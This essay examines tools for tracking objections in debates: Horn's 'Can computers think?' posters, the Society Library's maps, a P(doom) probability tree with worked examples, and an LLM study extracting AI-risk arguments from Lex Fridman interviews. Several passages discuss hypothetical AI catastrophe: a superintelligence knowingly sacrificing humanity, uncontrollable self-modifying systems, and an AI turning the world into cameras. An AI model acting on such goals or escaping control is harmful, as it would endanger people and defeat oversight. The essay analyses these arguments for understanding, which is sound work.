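Horn's team left readers to judge who was winning, whereas Dung's method would try to work that out. Many readers found this frustrating, and scholars asked "So, what's the answer?" after looking at five years of work.

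### Where a line of argument stops

Yoshimi uses "thread" for a chain of arguments in which each disputes the one before, and "leaf" for the last argument in the chain, which nobody has disputed. The leaves are the place to start looking for unanswered objections. Horn suggested that teachers have students pick a thread, find where it stops, and write the next argument.

Most threads were shorter than five or six moves. A controversial article can draw more than ten or twenty direct objections, but few of these lead to a long exchange. Yoshimi thinks this is because staying relevant gets harder with each reply. People stray from the topic, which the team called thread drift. The team ended a thread at the first irrelevant argument, which could then start a new thread.

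Turing's paper contains a small example. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing sharpened this into the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he did his calculations in a hurry. He expected his critic to answer that the surprise came from a creative act in Turing's own mind and was no credit to the machine.

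If we turn Turing's reply into the question "Do machines surprise people?", the critic's response hardly addresses it. Turing noticed this and complained that the critic had returned to the argument from consciousness. He still answered, saying that surprise takes the same creative act whether its source is a machine, a book or a person. A strict mapmaker would end the thread at "machines surprise me" and move the rest to the poster about consciousness. Someone who saw only the first poster could then think that Turing's critics had no response.

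Horn's rules for choosing arguments create more false endings. The team excluded anything that had appeared only in newsgroups, emails or conversation. They generally left out arguments that an author had made in passing, and they avoided tentative ones, on the grounds that cartographers rarely draw a lake that "may exist". They also omitted repeated rounds of the same exchange, nitpicking and the most forbidding technical work. These rules are sensible for a wall poster aimed at students, but they mean that a leaf is an argument to which the team found no reply that was published, definite, fairly accessible and new. A critic answered only in a newsgroup or a footnote would appear unanswered on the map.

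The layout also caused problems. To avoid a tangle of arrows, the team linked each argument to only one argument that it disputed. If a reply dealt with three objections, they had to rewrite it for each one or add a pointer like a footnote. They also squeezed the threads together to fit on seven sheets, and Yoshimi concedes that this largely hid the structure the maps were meant to show.

The posters mostly omit concessions because, according to Yoshimi, a concession adds no new argument and other people may still hold the claim that its author has given up. Horn's rules called for a note when an author published a change of mind, but the posters don't show when an author conceded in conversation or simply stopped defending the claim. Readers therefore can't tell from the posters whether the target of an objection privately accepted it or never read it.

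### When the mapmakers stop

The mapping site DebateGraph put Horn's maps online in 2007, with his blessing, so that anyone could edit them. According to DebateGraph's *Can computers think?*, it did so because the posters had taken a few people years to make and could not be updated as the debate changed. The first comment came from a self-described hardline Wittgensteinian, who thought that almost every box on the map was confused. The site's author replied that the confusion could lie in the debate itself or in the map's picture of it, and that open editing would let people fix either over time, but this depends on enough people editing.

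Horn's website still offers the original posters and lists no later edition. One of them covers connectionist networks, the precursors of today's language models, and the team finished researching it about 25 years before ChatGPT. A claim with no reply on that poster may have had a good answer for two decades. Yoshimi expected the maps to become historical documents if scholars ever agreed on whether computers can think. Scholars still disagree, but the maps are already historical, because a missing reply shows only that the team knew of none in 1997.

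### The Society Library's map of Diablo Canyon

Jamie Joyce runs the Society Library, a nonprofit that collects arguments, claims and evidence from many kinds of media and compiles them into databases, according to You Are Not So Smart's *How one organization is attempting to end analysis paralysis* (2024). One of its hand-built maps covers the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Joyce, in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, counts 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references. The references ranged from seismic safety hearings and economic assessments to activists' TikTok videos. Horn's rules would have excluded the videos, so this map is less likely than Horn's to miss a reply because of where it appeared.

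The work took roughly 8,000 hours, or about 80 minutes per entry. The staff stopped when the grant ran out. The map was unfinished and too large to fit on one screen. Joyce introduced it to readers of Hacker News, a technology forum, in *Mapping policy issues with debate graphs* and asked them to excuse the messy data.

The Society Library uses more than twenty kinds of link, compared with Horn's three. In Joyce's examples, one entry can support or refute another, qualify it, give evidence for it, supply a counterexample, assume it, state its contrapositive, or lower its probability. Some of these would help with tracking objections. A mapmaker can use the qualifying link for a reply that answers part of an objection, and the probability link for one that weakens a claim without defeating it. None of Joyce's eight examples is for a reply that misses the point. Each entry also has a revision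 history, which shows how people have reworded or refined the claim.

The Society Library now builds maps with AI, and Joyce says they are ten times as large. At the Diablo Canyon rate, a map that size would take about 80,000 hours by hand, or a year's work for forty people. Deep Tech Week's *The Society Library* lists some of the tools, including claim collectors, fact-checking models and autonomous research agents. These tools could make updating practical, which neither Horn's team nor the Diablo Canyon staff managed. Somebody still has to check that the links are right, and a map with 58,000 entries has far more of them. How well software extracts arguments is a separate question.

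Joyce says less about argument maps on AI. OpenAI's policy team asked for some, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked for a presentation on the Society Library's methods. Joyce also mentions an AI lab that wants to know which of "eleven distinct positions on AI development" its users favour. In the essay, Joyce does not say what came of these requests or describe any map of the arguments about AI risk.

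### The case for a map of AI risk, and the trouble with Kialo

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often count AI among the gravest risks, have discussed online whether to map their own arguments. One advocate of mapping had noticed, in research on war and international relations, that authors often failed to deal seriously with existing counterarguments and that readers struggled to find out who had answered what. With a searchable map, anyone could look up a point and see whether somebody had responded. The advocate also wanted maps to flag every claim that depends on a discredited study, after coming across an apparently flawed experiment on prediction markets that 50 to 100 later studies had cited.

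The public website Kialo already lets users post short points for and against a claim, then points for and against those, and vote on how much each one matters. An effective altruist who had experimented with it had many complaints, including that the points are too short and too detached from the literature, so readers misunderstand them. They also complained that the votes are little help in judging which points are important, and that there are an overwhelming number of objections in some places while obvious ones are missing in others.

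Gaps like these undermine Kialo as a record, because a blank under an objection could mean that nobody has an answer, or that nobody who knows the answer has visited the page. The same user suggested that such people stay away partly because writers get no credit on a map for restating an old point well or drawing attention to a neglected one. Writers in the AI debate build much of their reputation by doing these things.

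Others doubted that maps would help with the AI debate in particular. One thought they would add little clarity because the hard part is putting the reasons for one's views into words. If an expert's pessimism rests on years of half-articulated impressions, a mapmaker has no stated argument to record.

### Scott Alexander's four objections

In May 2026 Scott Alexander went further on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. His post *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* argues that the whole enterprise is doomed. Alexander awards grants and often hears from people who want to map arguments or "solve debate", but he always turns them down.

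1. Real arguments don't break down into premises and conclusions. Suppose it is true that lockdowns hurt the economy. Nothing follows about whether a particular lockdown was a bad idea until someone has measured the damage, compared it with the benefits and settled on a theory of what is good. A person who opposes lockdowns as a violation of civil rights will say that the whole calculation misses the point. A diagram with more circles is more accurate, but with enough of them the reader ends up fighting the map.
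2. Arguments rarely turn on a false fact or a named fallacy. Alexander had sat on a panel about why people disagree over AI risk, and the closest it came to an answer was that some people give a lot of weight to a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself smarter. Others distrust theoretical arguments and assume that things rarely change very fast. Neither side has made a mistake that a map could mark.
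3. The tools attract no users. A debating app needs two compatible people who want the same argument at the same time. People online like taking potshots, and almost nobody is looking for a longer and more finicky way to argue.
4. Nothing like this has worked in two thousand years. People have picked up some formal logic and some good rules for weighing evidence, but no app or institution has changed the mechanics of arguing and caught on.

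Joyce replied at length. According to a note on the reply, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rewrote it in Alexander's voice for fun. Horn's team kept close to the original authors' words, so they would have had to decide whose words these were. But Joyce published the reply under the Society Library's name, which is enough to treat its statements as commitments in Hamblin's sense.

On premises and conclusions, Joyce answers that the map is made up of the further questions, such as how large the damage was, what it is being compared with, and whether it outweighs a civil right. Each question becomes an entry with its own evidence and counterarguments, and the links between entries can express much more than "therefore". This answers the charge that maps squeeze everything into syllogisms. It does less to help readers weigh competing considerations, because a map can have one entry for economic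 damage and another for civil rights without showing how to trade them off. Joyce says that people could run calculations over a map using whatever weights they prefer, but describes this as a project that still needs funding.

Alexander had also joked that maps might suit people with poor working memory. Joyce sensibly replied that nobody can hold an argument with a thousand parts in working memory, which is why people write things down. A map too big for a screen still needs something else to make it readable, and the Society Library turns its maps into reports and decision-making models for clients. Overall, the objection has been partly answered.

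Joyce agrees that named fallacies are usually red herrings and that the cruxes of real debates usually concern how to weigh different kinds of evidence. The objection about false facts and fallacies is therefore conceded, with the qualification that Joyce denies ever having claimed otherwise. It counts against the grant applicants Alexander had in mind, who did make the claim. The concession probably matters more for AI than for a nuclear plant. If the panel was right, a complete map of the AI-risk debate could mark every objection as answered and leave both sides as far apart as before. Such a map might still be worth having if it helped newcomers quickly find the disagreement about theory.

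Joyce disputes the history. He cites Socrates, who cross-examined people step by step, courts and academic disciplines, which keep structured records of argument, and Thomas Aquinas, who built his *Summa Theologica* out of objections, replies and resolutions. Aquinas is the best of these examples because he used a specific format for recording objections and answers, and Turing's list has much the same shape seven centuries later. Wikipedia, which Joyce also cites, is weaker evidence because, as he says, it isn't an argument map. And if Plato's *Republic* counts as a debate map, so does almost any careful book, and the success of careful books is no reason to fund a database. This objection is partly answered too, since written records of objections and replies have lasted, but Joyce has no comparable success to show for diagrams.

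### Arguers and readers

Joyce calls the problem of attracting users Alexander's strongest argument, and agrees that people fighting on Twitter don't want a more rigorous way to fight. The Society Library is intended for people outside the fight, such as council members about to vote, policy analysts, mediators and people who haven't made up their minds. They would use its maps to follow an argument between other people, as juries, appeal courts and later law students use the record of a trial.

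Whether this answers the objection or replaces it depends on which claim the objection was aimed at, and Yoshimi's test helps here. Joyce concedes that people who want to argue won't use these tools, saying that an app that promises to fix debate for the masses "is in fact doomed", and claims instead that readers will use a reference work. But Alexander began with a broader point, that getting users is the hardest problem for any social technology, and this applies to the new claim as well. Joyce says that people will use a map and gives examples, including a mediator who helps cities with ballot decisions, a senator and a think tank that wanted policy advice, and more than thirty university students who learned the methods.

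This only partly answers the broader point. Joyce gives no figures for how many people read the maps and no example of a decision that a map changed. Several of the examples show interest in the group's research methods rather than demand for maps. Joyce therefore replaces the claim Alexander attacked, which was about arguers, with one about readers, and gives some evidence for the new claim.

The move also has a drawback that Joyce doesn't discuss. A trial record is reliable partly because the lawyers on both sides are in the room and will object if something is wrong. If the people who argue about AI never look at a map, they won't correct it or fill in its blanks, even though they know best what they meant. Yoshua Bengio made such a correction after the Munk Debate, when he found the wrong probability under his name.

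Some of Alexander's readers, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, thought he had given up on arguers too quickly. One wrote that taking notes together lets people leave a point for later without losing it, and makes conceding a point feel safer because both can see how much of the disagreement is left. Another proposed a map modeled on Wikipedia that would keep the best failed arguments visible, so that someone halfway through one could skip ahead to where it fails. A third remembered outlining an argument in college to people who accepted the first point and then rejected the second on exactly the opposite grounds. This commenter suspected that some people dislike written records because records make lying harder.

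## A probability tree of AI catastrophe

An argument map can list every objection to a claim without showing how much the claim affects anyone's conclusion. A probability tree can show that effect while listing few of the objections. It divides the future into cases that don't overlap, and each user enters how likely each case is and how likely a catastrophe would be in it. Combining these numbers gives the user's overall probability of catastrophe, which people in the AI debate often call "P(doom)".

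In May 2026 a team led by Sean Herrington at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which participants work together on research projects, published a tree of this kind. *We made a map of the doom debate*, by Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, starts with how much people disagree about the probability of human extinction. It puts Yann LeCun's estimate below 0.01% and that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy above 99.99%. The team wanted a framework that both men could use, so they required every part to be acceptable to people with any view, a rule they call "worldview independence". They concluded that every part had to be a mathematical statement, since people agree on little else.

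The statement they chose is a basic rule of probability:

P(E) = P(A) · P(E | A) + P(¬A) · P(E | ¬A)

E is the catastrophe happening within some chosen number of years. A is any condition that may or may not hold, and P(E | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if A holds. The formula is true for any A, but several readers thought a particular choice of A was a pointless way to divide up the future.

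The tree applies the formula at four branching points.

1. Does AI make the catastrophe more likely? If it doesn't, the remaining danger comes from things like nuclear war and natural pandemics.
2. If it does, does most of the danger come from a single AI or from several?
3. If it comes from a single AI, does that AI have an internal model of the danger it is causing? A simple missile-detection system that a nuclear power trusts to retaliate would not.
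4. If the AI has such a model, does it expect the catastrophe? A superintelligence that knowingly sacrifices humanity for its goals does, while one that has made a mistake does not.

Users enter nine numbers to describe a complete worldview, one for each of the four branching points and one for the chance of catastrophe at each of the five endpoints. They can also enter a number higher up the tree and ignore the branches below it. Users choose the timeframe and the event, which could be "everyone dies" or the release of a bioweapon, so two people's totals are comparable only if they chose the same timeframe and event.

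While trying to separate the cases in the tree, the team noticed that they had been assuming a dangerous AI would want the catastrophe. They now think it much more likely than they did before that a powerful and otherwise well-behaved AI could cause one by accident. They compare people who dismiss this possibility to a chimpanzee who reasons that humans are clever enough to reach the moon, so they could never be dumb enough to cause climate change.

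### Ann, Ben and the crux analysis

Two imaginary users, Ann and Ben, can show how to compare worldviews with the tree. To keep the arithmetic short, they use only the first branching point. Let a be the chance that AI worsens the danger, p the chance of catastrophe if it does, and q the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't. The total chance of catastrophe is a·p + (1 − a)·q.

Ann sets a = 0.8, p = 0.3 and q = 0.02, which gives 0.24 + 0.004, or 24.4%. Ben sets a = 0.5, p = 0.04 and q = 0.02, which gives 0.02 + 0.01, or 3%.

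The sensitivity analysis measures how fast a user's total changes as one number changes. This rate is the derivative of the total with respect to that number, which is p − q for a, a for p, and 1 − a for q. Ben's derivative for a is only 0.02 because he thinks the world is almost equally safe whether or not AI worsens the danger. Ann's is 0.28, fourteen times as large.

The crux analysis compares two people by letting each adopt the other's answer to one question at a time.

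| Change | Ann's total (24.4% at first) | Ben's total (3% at first) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the other's a | 16% | 3.6% |
| Adopts the other's p | 3.6% | 16% |

The main crux is p, because Ann and Ben would almost agree if Ben persuaded her about it. They also disagree about whether AI worsens the danger. Ann's estimate would change a lot if she accepted Ben's view on that question, but Ben's would change by only 0.6 percentage points if he accepted hers.

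Ann and Ben are 21.4 points apart, but Ann's two possible changes add up to 29.2 points and Ben's to 13.6. The totals don't match the gap because the formula multiplies a by p, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. The analysis can rank the questions for each person, but it can't show what share of the disagreement each question accounts for.

Agreeing on one question can move two people's totals further apart. Suppose Ben had set q at 0.05 because he worries more than Ann about dangers unrelated to AI. If Ann adopted his figure, her total would rise to 25%, further from his 4.5%. Herrington and colleagues show such cases with a bar that points left instead of right.

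Users can enter a range instead of a single number. If Ann puts p between 0.2 and 0.4, her total runs from 16.4% to 32.4%. When several numbers have ranges, the site can either combine all the extremes or, as the team recommends, treat each range as the middle 80% of possibilities and simulate the result. The crux analysis does not account for whether any evidence could settle a question, unlike forecasters' measures of how informative a crux is.

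The site also offers ready-made worldviews for prominent figures. An AI estimated these from the figures' public statements, and the figures have not endorsed them. Each worldview requires up to nine numbers, most of them on questions that few public figures have answered in those terms. A crux between two of these worldviews is therefore a difference between two AI guesses, and we may learn little from it about the people named.

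### Numbers without arguments

The tree can show where two people's numbers differ, but it doesn't record their objections or replies. Suppose Ben sets p at 4% because he expects engineers to give AI systems safe goals. Ann objects that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system ends up with the goals its designers chose. Ben can't think of a reply, but he leaves the number at 4%. The tree looks the same as it would if he had answered her well. If Ben later raises p to 10%, the tree shows the change but not whether Ann's objection contributed to it.

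Identical numbers can also hide a disagreement. Suppose LeCun and his Munk Debate partner Melanie Mitchell had entered the same low figure for p, LeCun because he trusted engineers to make superhuman AI safe and Mitchell because she doubted that it was coming soon. The crux analysis would have given them nothing to discuss. An objection to LeCun's confidence in engineers would not affect Mitchell's reason, and nobody could tell from the tree which of them needed to answer it.

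A single number also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes splitting a person's view into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A probability of 25% could stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0, the view of someone who claims to know a lot, or for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, the view of someone who knows almost nothing and leans three to one against. Lohn suggests asking people separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. Ben's answers would at least show Ann whether his 4% rests on reasons she could attack. The tree's ranges help a little, but a wide range shows her only that Ben is unsure.

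An earlier project linked arguments to probabilities more closely. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a software model of the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, based on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The part about whether AI will be easy to improve once it reaches human level includes claims about evolution, the brain and the history of AI. One is that the human neocortex has a uniform structure, which might mean that intelligence depends on one simple method. The model separates the probability that this claim is true from how strongly it bears on AI. A critic can therefore direct an objection at either part, but the model doesn't record whether anyone answered it.

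*It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone! Take this* introduces another tool, a calculator in which users build their own trees. Each node has a text field where they can explain their number and answer obvious objections in advance. They can't adjust a calculated result just because they dislike it, but they can apply a "skepticism" slider, which works like an extra requirement that they are unable to name. If Ben's inputs imply 40% and he sets the slider to 0.5, the result falls to 20%. The slider puts a number on his unstated objection, but nobody can reply to that objection until he says what it is. The tool's developer found useful maps hard to build, and admitted wanting to fudge the numbers and hide behind a good story.

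### Readers' objections to the questions

Most of the criticism under Herrington and colleagues' post concerned the choice of branching points. One reader thought it basically irrelevant whether a superintelligence has a model of existential catastrophe, and guessed that the team had added the question because of things LeCun had said. The team replied that they had added it after realising that "AI" also covers older programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and that systems with some idea of what they are doing pose a different kind of danger. The reader answered that specialised programs belong in a separate category. The team agreed that the scenarios were very different, but said they had to split them explicitly because "AI" is used so broadly. They added that parts of any shared structure would be "absolutely meaningless to some people and essential to others". This is a large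 concession, because it means a question can satisfy worldview independence and still be useless to many of the people it was meant for.

The same reader listed three questions that seemed to be missing: whether AI will improve slowly or fast once it becomes very capable, whether today's methods for making AI safe will keep working, and whether governments will take the risk of extinction seriously. The reply to the first was that users can change the timeframe. But the timeframe concerns when a catastrophe might happen, not how fast AI improves, so this objection was deflected, probably through a misreading. The other two got no reply, although the reader had admitted that too many questions would make the tree unwieldy.

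A second reader also saw no use for the last two branching points, and said that the most important questions were how hard it is to make AI safe and whether governments would agree to a strong treaty banning its development. No reply appears under this comment. Leaving out the treaty question is a serious omission. Suppose Ann and Ben both think that, if AI worsens the danger, the chance of catastrophe is 2% with a treaty and 42% without one. Ann gives a treaty a 30% chance, so her p is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.42, or 30%. Ben gives it a 95% chance, so his p is 4%. These are the numbers they entered earlier. According to the crux analysis, they disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they actually agree about that and disagree about how likely a treaty is.

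The tree could include a treaty, since the formula works for any condition. But the formula doesn't show which conditions matter, so the team had to judge that itself, and its judgement depends on its worldview.

People sometimes reject a breakdown altogether. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a follow-up to the 2022 project, presents an interactive version of an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of six steps. The funder Open Philanthropy had asked other researchers to review the argument and give their own figures. The median of the resulting totals was 9.15%, but the model shows no total for a few reviewers because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps. The missing totals at least show that someone objected to the structure. In the AI Safety Camp tree, a user who rejects a question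 can skip it by entering a number higher up, and the tree doesn't record why.

One member of the camp project came to doubt that the team was ready to assign probabilities. *are we locked into p doom* describes a different tree the group worked on, which started from "Dangerous AI occurs". Its branch on the abilities of AI had about a dozen parts, while the branch on the world around the AI had two, both arguably certain already. The participant sorted the claims in the team's trees into facts anyone can check, forecasts, and definitions presented as facts, and called estimates for the definitions "just intuitions cosplaying in mathematical structure".

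The participant's example of a definition is the claim that a sufficiently capable AI will develop instrumental goals, meaning goals it pursues because they help it achieve other goals. That looks more like a vague forecast, because people could test it if they specified how capable "sufficiently capable" is. The complaint fits the first question in the published tree better. Herrington and colleagues admit in a footnote that "AI makes the catastrophe more likely" is hard to define precisely and that they had debated it among themselves. Ann's 0.8 and Ben's 0.5 may therefore be answers to different questions.

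The participant then built a separate tool that starts from the world's vulnerability rather than from the AI. It multiplies three probabilities: that dangerous conditions can change, that AI can change them, and that they get worse faster than people can correct them. The new tree avoids arguments about what an AI wants, but its first probability is surely close to one. The participant had made the same complaint about the neglected branch. The participant also concedes that nobody can separate AI's contribution from that of other pressures, such as climate change and geopolitics. Ann and Ben face the same difficulty when they try to choose a value for a.

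## Extracting arguments about AI risk from podcast interviews

A guest on a three-hour podcast will almost always give dozens of reasons for their views, while someone filling in a probability tree can enter 4% without giving any. Lex Fridman has interviewed hundreds of researchers, executives and writers on his podcast and asked many of them about AI, so the transcripts contain more reasoning than most teams could map by hand. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract that reasoning. The study was first posted in December 2025. Its September 2026 revision covers episodes 1 to 493, except for two that were unavailable, and spans April 2018 to March 2026.

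They wanted to know where opposing arguments diverge, not who had failed to answer whom. But anyone tracking objections has to find the conflicting claims first, which is slow work for people.

### From an interview to a chain of premises

Two "workers", a DeepSeek model and Anthropic's Claude, do each task independently. An "integrator", OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares their output with the source and picks one version or writes a better one.

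The models begin by summarising what each guest said about AI's risks and its effects on people, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. From the summary they extract reasoning chains, each of which consists of a conclusion, the premises that support it and the links between them. They sort the premises into five types:

- **Factual:** something is or was the case. LeCun says that engineers made turbojets safe by refining the designs over decades.
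- **Forecast:** something will happen. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually.
- **Causal:** one thing produces, prevents or changes another. The investor Ray Dalio says that automation widens gaps in wealth.
- **Evaluative:** something is good or bad. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman prefers real human company to AI.
- **Definitional:** a term means such and such. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen holds that claims nobody can test are religious speculation and not science.

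The "factual" label describes the form of a statement, so even a statement that no one could check can receive it. For example, the models apply it to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI systems built to capture intimacy are "psychological and social weapons of mass destruction".

The models also write down premises that the speaker left out but the argument needs. Roman Yampolskiy says that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to run for a century without a bug. The models add the premise that nobody has ever produced such software, which he would surely accept. Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI risk in the study, 76% rest on at least one unstated premise.

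To check this stage, two doctoral students extracted arguments themselves from thirty randomly chosen summaries and compared their results with the models'. In November 2025 one or both had reservations about 11 of the 109 chains, and they had found arguments that the models missed. When they repeated the check on the same summaries with output from June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, and neither found any invented content.

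That is a good result, but the students worked from the summaries rather than the transcripts, so they could not tell what a summary had left out. They also checked only the extraction, and the study's main findings depend on what the models did next.

### Conflicts and their roots

The models sorted the conclusions by topic and labelled each one optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Pairing every optimist's argument with every pessimist's, and removing 40 pairs in which both came from the same person, left 9,182 pairs. Because all of these pairs come from 193 conclusions, Koçak and colleagues treat the conclusions, not the pairs, as the independent units when they calculate their margins of error.

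The models checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions in each pair. If so, the pair did not count as a real disagreement. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs counted as real disagreements, compared with only 37% on jobs and 26% on personal relationships, where the two sides often talk about different things. For example, someone can believe both that companion robots help isolated people and that companies will use the robots to manipulate their customers.

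The models then looked for divergences, where a premise on one side is incompatible with a premise on the other. They classed each divergence as a root or a derivative by judging whether settling one dispute would make another disappear. For example, if two people disagree about whether a bridge is safe only because they disagree about how much traffic it carries, the dispute about traffic is the root and the dispute about safety is derivative.

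A pair can have several roots, and about two-thirds of the 19,499 divergences on existential risk were roots.

The table gives each premise type's average share of the roots. The figure in brackets is that type's share of all the premises in the same arguments, which is the share of the roots we would expect if people were equally likely to disagree about every type of premise.

| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
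|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Guests on both sides state many facts, but they mostly disagree about how things work and what will happen. In the debate about jobs, nearly half the roots are forecasts, mostly about whether new work will replace old work as it has before. Values and definitions matter more in the debate about relationships, where people disagree about what counts as real companionship. But that comparison is based on only 65 conclusions, and values and definitions could exceed their baselines by chance.

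The ranking for existential risk also depends on how the types are defined. The first version of the study had four types, none of them specifically for forecasts, and the appendix to the revised version still describes a forecast as a kind of factual premise. Together, forecasts and factual premises make up 44.7% of the roots, more than causal claims. The finding that forecasts cause a disproportionate share of the problems doesn't depend on the ranking.

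One objection is that a method based on transcripts will miss the values people leave unspoken. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models fill in unstated premises, including 42.5% of the evaluative ones, and that an adversarial collaboration between forecasters reached a similar conclusion. This partly answers the objection, but some of the arguments the study classes as optimistic would alarm most people. Four guests took comfort in the idea that machines could carry life from Earth to other planets even if biological humans died out. A pessimist might agree with every forecast in that argument and still call the outcome a catastrophe.

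The conflicts and their roots had no human check comparable to the students', though while developing the instructions, the team read cases where the workers disagreed. In the final run on existential risk, 74% of the time both workers found the conflict that the integrator settled on, and 60% of the time both placed it in exactly the same premises. Both matched the final decision about roots in 73% of cases. Even perfect agreement between models would be limited evidence, since model judges can share a mistake.

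### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The study's main example for existential risk compares LeCun, in episode 416, with Yampolskiy, in episode 431. LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concludes that controlling superintelligence in the long run is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, and that nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

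One person could not fully hold both views, because a manageable risk is one that somebody can control. But a person could easily accept that there are no guarantees and still think the risk manageable, as LeCun seems to. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that designing guardrails will take many rounds of correction and that no mathematical proof of safety will settle the matter. Four of Yampolskiy's eight premises concern bugs, proofs and self-modifying code, and they mainly support the claim that safety can't be guaranteed, which LeCun more or less accepts.

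The models found seven divergences and traced them to three roots.

| Question | LeCun | Yampolskiy | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? | We will build systems as smart as a cat first and add guardrails as we go | Systems will keep improving, modify themselves and meet malicious people | Forecast |
| Can good AI systems contain rogue ones? | Many groups will build AI, and the good systems can police the bad | An existential failure leaves no second chance | Causal |
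| Does the history of countermeasures apply here? | Every breakthrough has brought countermeasures | An existential failure leaves no second chance | Factual |

The other four disagreements concern guardrails added step by step, rules that make AI obey people, whether better systems are safer, and whether AI resembles a turbojet or a perpetual motion machine. In the models, all four derive from the question about gradual progress.

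The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* casts doubt on that. Fridman asks whether people could anticipate the dangers and defend against them, and Yampolskiy replies, "We can definitely keep up for a while." He argues that they can't do so indefinitely, because defenders have to protect everything and an attacker needs only one gap. Later he says that if the only disagreement is whether this takes years or decades, he can accept decades. He also compares a guardrail to a fence that one can climb, tunnel under or walk around, and those weaknesses remain even if AI advances slowly.

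If LeCun persuaded Yampolskiy that progress would be gradual, most of their other disputes would probably remain. Pace matters somewhat to Yampolskiy, who worries that a model could become dangerous partway through training, before anyone tests it. But by the study's own test, "no second chance" looks more like the root of their disagreement than gradual progress does.

Koçak and colleagues also remark that the two men do not differ over values, because both treat extinction as unacceptable. That is very likely true, but none of the 23 premises in the two chains is a value judgment, so comparing the chains could not have revealed a disagreement between stated values.

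### Premises without a reply

A tracker would need to show which of LeCun's premises Yampolskiy doesn't address, and vice versa. All eight of Yampolskiy's premises appear in at least one divergence. Eight of LeCun's fifteen appear in none, but five of those eight are about bioweapons and persuasion, which Yampolskiy's argument never brings up, so we can't infer anything from his silence on them.

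The important objection is LeCun's claim about motives. He argues that social species such as baboons and wolves have a built-in desire to dominate, and that people have no good reason to build that desire into AI when they want it to be submissive. Yampolskiy's extracted chain contains no response to this. The claim is close to the objection about evolved drives from the shutdown example, and five guests in the study made some version of it.

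In the full interview, Fridman read Yampolskiy a post in which LeCun said that people build AI and therefore control its risks. Yampolskiy answered that developers no longer design these systems in the old sense. He said they supply data and computing power, the system grows like a plant, and they then spend years finding out what it can do. This is much the same reply as in the shutdown example, and it too only partly answers the objection.

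Yampolskiy came closer to answering LeCun's objection, though by accident. When Fridman suggested building machines that doubt themselves, Yampolskiy imagined one that worried about whether the cameras were recording. It would add a second camera, then a third, and eventually turn the whole world into cameras. This machine does enormous harm without any wish to dominate, which is the kind of example needed to answer LeCun. Since Yampolskiy was responding to a different question, a tracker would have to decide whether to count this as a reply.

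On the other side, the premise that most needs a reply is that an existential failure leaves no second chance. The models set it against LeCun's claims about good AI and countermeasures, but neither explains how people would survive a first failure of that size. The interview again includes a reason that the chain lacks. LeCun calls it "ridiculous" to think that getting AI slightly wrong would kill everyone, because engineers will notice unexpected behaviour and correct it. This is a fair reason for systems as smart as a cat, but it doesn't address what happens when a system is too powerful to correct, so this objection is partly answered too.

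A reader who relied on the two chains would have recorded both objections as unanswered. The summary may have dropped the missing passages, or they may be in other chains from the same interviews, because the models compare single arguments, not everything two people said. There may also be better replies elsewhere. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he enjoyed having little debates with LeCun, his "Facebook buddy", and the study doesn't cover Facebook.

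### Opponents who never met

LeCun and Yampolskiy are unusual in having argued with each other. Most of the 9,182 pairs are of people Fridman interviewed separately, often years apart. A divergence shows that two positions conflict and that somebody who holds one needs an answer to the other, but it doesn't show that anyone asked for that answer or withheld it.

The comparison between Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI risk, shows how a tracker could go badly wrong. Andreessen objects that arguments for AI risk contradict themselves, because they describe a machine clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it. The models compared this with Yudkowsky's claim that an AI able to find security flaws could reach the internet. By the relevance test that Horn's team used, Yudkowsky's claim is not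 a reply because it doesn't address the alleged contradiction, so a tracker might mark the objection as deflected. But Yudkowsky appeared in episode 368 and Andreessen in episode 386, so Yudkowsky couldn't have been deflecting what Andreessen said on the show.

Unstated premises create another risk of unfairness. In the study's comparison on jobs, Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI to make society richer, while Dalio wants governments to treat automation as an emergency. The models found four root divergences between the two men. Three depend on premises that the models supplied for Dalio, such as that the harm to workers won't correct itself without deliberate policy. He may well believe that, but someone would have to ask him before adding it to a commitment store, Hamblin's record of what a speaker has accepted and can be held to.

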